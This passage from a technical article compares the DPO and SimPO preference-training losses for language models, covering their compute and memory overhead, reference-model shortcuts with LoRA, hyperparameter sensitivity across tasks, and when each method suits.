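A rough count of the computation explains the 20%. A forward pass runs a text through the network, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients, takes about twice as much work. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recompute them during the backward pass, which adds another forward pass. Training on one output then takes the equivalent of four forward passes, and training on a pair takes eight. The reference model needs no gradients, so it adds only two forward passes per pair, and removing it saves two out of ten.

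With the Adam optimiser and mixed precision, a model in training typically needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter for its weights, gradients and optimiser state. DPO's frozen reference model needs another 2 bytes per parameter for its weights. Removing it saves 2 of those 18 bytes, or about 11%, and the percentage is somewhat lower once intermediate results are included.

DPO can match SimPO's memory use if the developer computes the reference log-likelihoods before training. Storing the two log-likelihoods for each of UltraFeedback's 61,135 training pairs takes about half a megabyte.

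The time saving shrinks as well, because the reference model processes each pair only once, however often the developer reuses the results. By the same count, the reference model accounts for 20% of the computation in a single pass over the data, about 8% in three passes and 2% in a search of twelve single-pass runs. The results can be reused only if the pairs and the reference model stay fixed. If the developer samples new outputs in each round, the reference model has to score them all. Methods such as TR-DPO update the reference model during training, which makes the stored values obsolete.

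Adapters are another way to avoid a second copy of the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains only small matrices, whose output is added to that of the original layers. Switching the adapter off restores the starting model, which is the reference model DPO normally needs.

Avoiding a second copy of the weights matters more when training an adapter than in full training, because the adapter needs so little memory that the copy would be the largest addition. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the copy would take 26 GB, while an adapter with 12 million parameters needs about 0.2 GB for its weights, gradients and optimiser records. Using the same model with the adapter off as the reference saves memory but not time, because the program still has to run the model a second time unless the developer stores the log-likelihoods. This method also requires the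 reference model to be the starting checkpoint. If supervised fine-tuning used its own adapter, the developer has to merge that adapter into the weights first.

### The cost of finding good settings

SimPO saves little time per run compared with the time a hyperparameter search takes. If a SimPO run takes 80% as long as a DPO run, 15 SimPO runs take as long as 12 DPO runs. A full grid over the SimPO paper's ranges would require 48 runs, which would take about as long as 38 DPO runs. Jang and colleagues count one setting to tune for DPO and two for SimPO, in addition to the learning rate.

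SimPO's larger search might still be unnecessary if most of its settings work well. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* by training Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model, on a dataset about safety and helpfulness. They tested it on prompts from another dataset and scored the answers with a reward model. The experiments took about 86,000 GPU-hours.

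With the best settings for each, the two losses performed similarly. SimPO's answers won 51.1% of direct comparisons and DPO's won 47.5%, and SimPO's were 23% shorter. The gap was wider among less successful runs, and DPO won only 44.3% when each method's 75th-percentile run was compared. Many DPO runs hardly improved on the fine-tuned model. Ahrabian and colleagues conclude that SimPO is the best starting point, with β between 1 and 1.5 and γ around 1.2.

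Part of DPO's apparent sensitivity comes from the ranges Ahrabian and colleagues searched. They varied DPO's β from 0.01 to 0.5, a factor of 50, and SimPO's from 1 to 2.5, a factor of only 2.5. A wider range includes more poor runs. They say they extended the ranges until results levelled off or became very erratic, but a developer who already knows that DPO works best at a low β would avoid many of the failures.

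Length-normalised DPO had much of SimPO's advantage. It was also more stable than plain DPO across settings and shortened answers by 16%. Some of SimPO's robustness therefore seems to come from averaging over tokens, which doesn't require removing the reference model.

Recommended settings also transfer poorly between tasks. The next table gives the best values of β that Gorbatovski and colleagues found.

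| Model | Task | Best β for DPO | Best β for SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Summarisation | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Chat | 0.01 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chat | 0.003 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | Chat | 0.005 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Mathematics | 0.1 | 20 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | Mathematics | 0.05 | 20 |

The best β varies by a factor of 33 for DPO and 40 for SimPO, though within chat it varies less for SimPO. SimPO also requires tuning the margin, γ. On the same data, the best ratio of γ to β was 0.8 for the smaller Qwen model and 0.05 for the larger one.

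Some newer reference-free losses try to remove the extra search. Fan and colleagues' ξ-DPO uses a percentile rule to set the target from the data before training. Jang and colleagues' IRPO learns a separate target for each pair. It trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell preferred outputs from dispreferred ones, and computes the target from the discriminator's predictions for the two outputs. This leaves only β and the learning rate to tune.

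With length normalisation, IRPO beat SimPO on the length-controlled measure in one of four settings (52.3% against 50.7%) and lost by 2 to 5 points in the others. The discriminator also brings back some of the overhead of a second model. It had 1 billion parameters for Llama 3 8B, but for Mistral 7B it was as large as the model being trained. Unlike a reference model, it also had to be trained.

### Conditions that favour each method

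*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference training, recommends SimPO as the default for developers with moderate computing power and reasonable data. It recommends DPO when the preference data are good and varied, when the reference model suits the domain, or when a simple baseline is enough. The review bases its claim that SimPO consistently outperforms DPO on the 2024 paper, but later tests support this mainly for length-controlled chat scores. The review also says that SimPO's target margin regularises the model, but in the experiments by Meng and colleagues, a larger margin lowered the likelihood of preferred outputs and eventually made the text worse.

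SimPO is the better choice for a chat model that should give concise answers, especially if the model can generate its own preference pairs and a good reward model can label them. The case for SimPO is stronger if the starting checkpoint is weak or the developer can make only one pass over the data. The time and memory SimPO saves matter most when the pairs change from round to round, because a developer using DPO then can't reuse stored reference log-likelihoods.

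DPO, preferably with length normalisation, suits training recipes that must improve mathematics and knowledge as well as chat. Using a fixed dataset or an adapter removes most of its overhead, and DPO makes better use of repeated passes when preference data are scarce. It also did better than SimPO when the model had seen only 1% to 5% of the usual fine-tuning data. Ahrabian and colleagues would choose length-normalised DPO over SimPO where drifting far from the starting checkpoint could damage other abilities, though they did not test those abilities.

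All these comparisons used models with at most 14 billion parameters. The differences between methods are mostly smaller than those between good and bad data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites an earlier study in which better preference data improved results by 8%, while replacing DPO with PPO improved them by 2.5%. A developer choosing between a second round of tuning and better labels will probably gain more from the labels.
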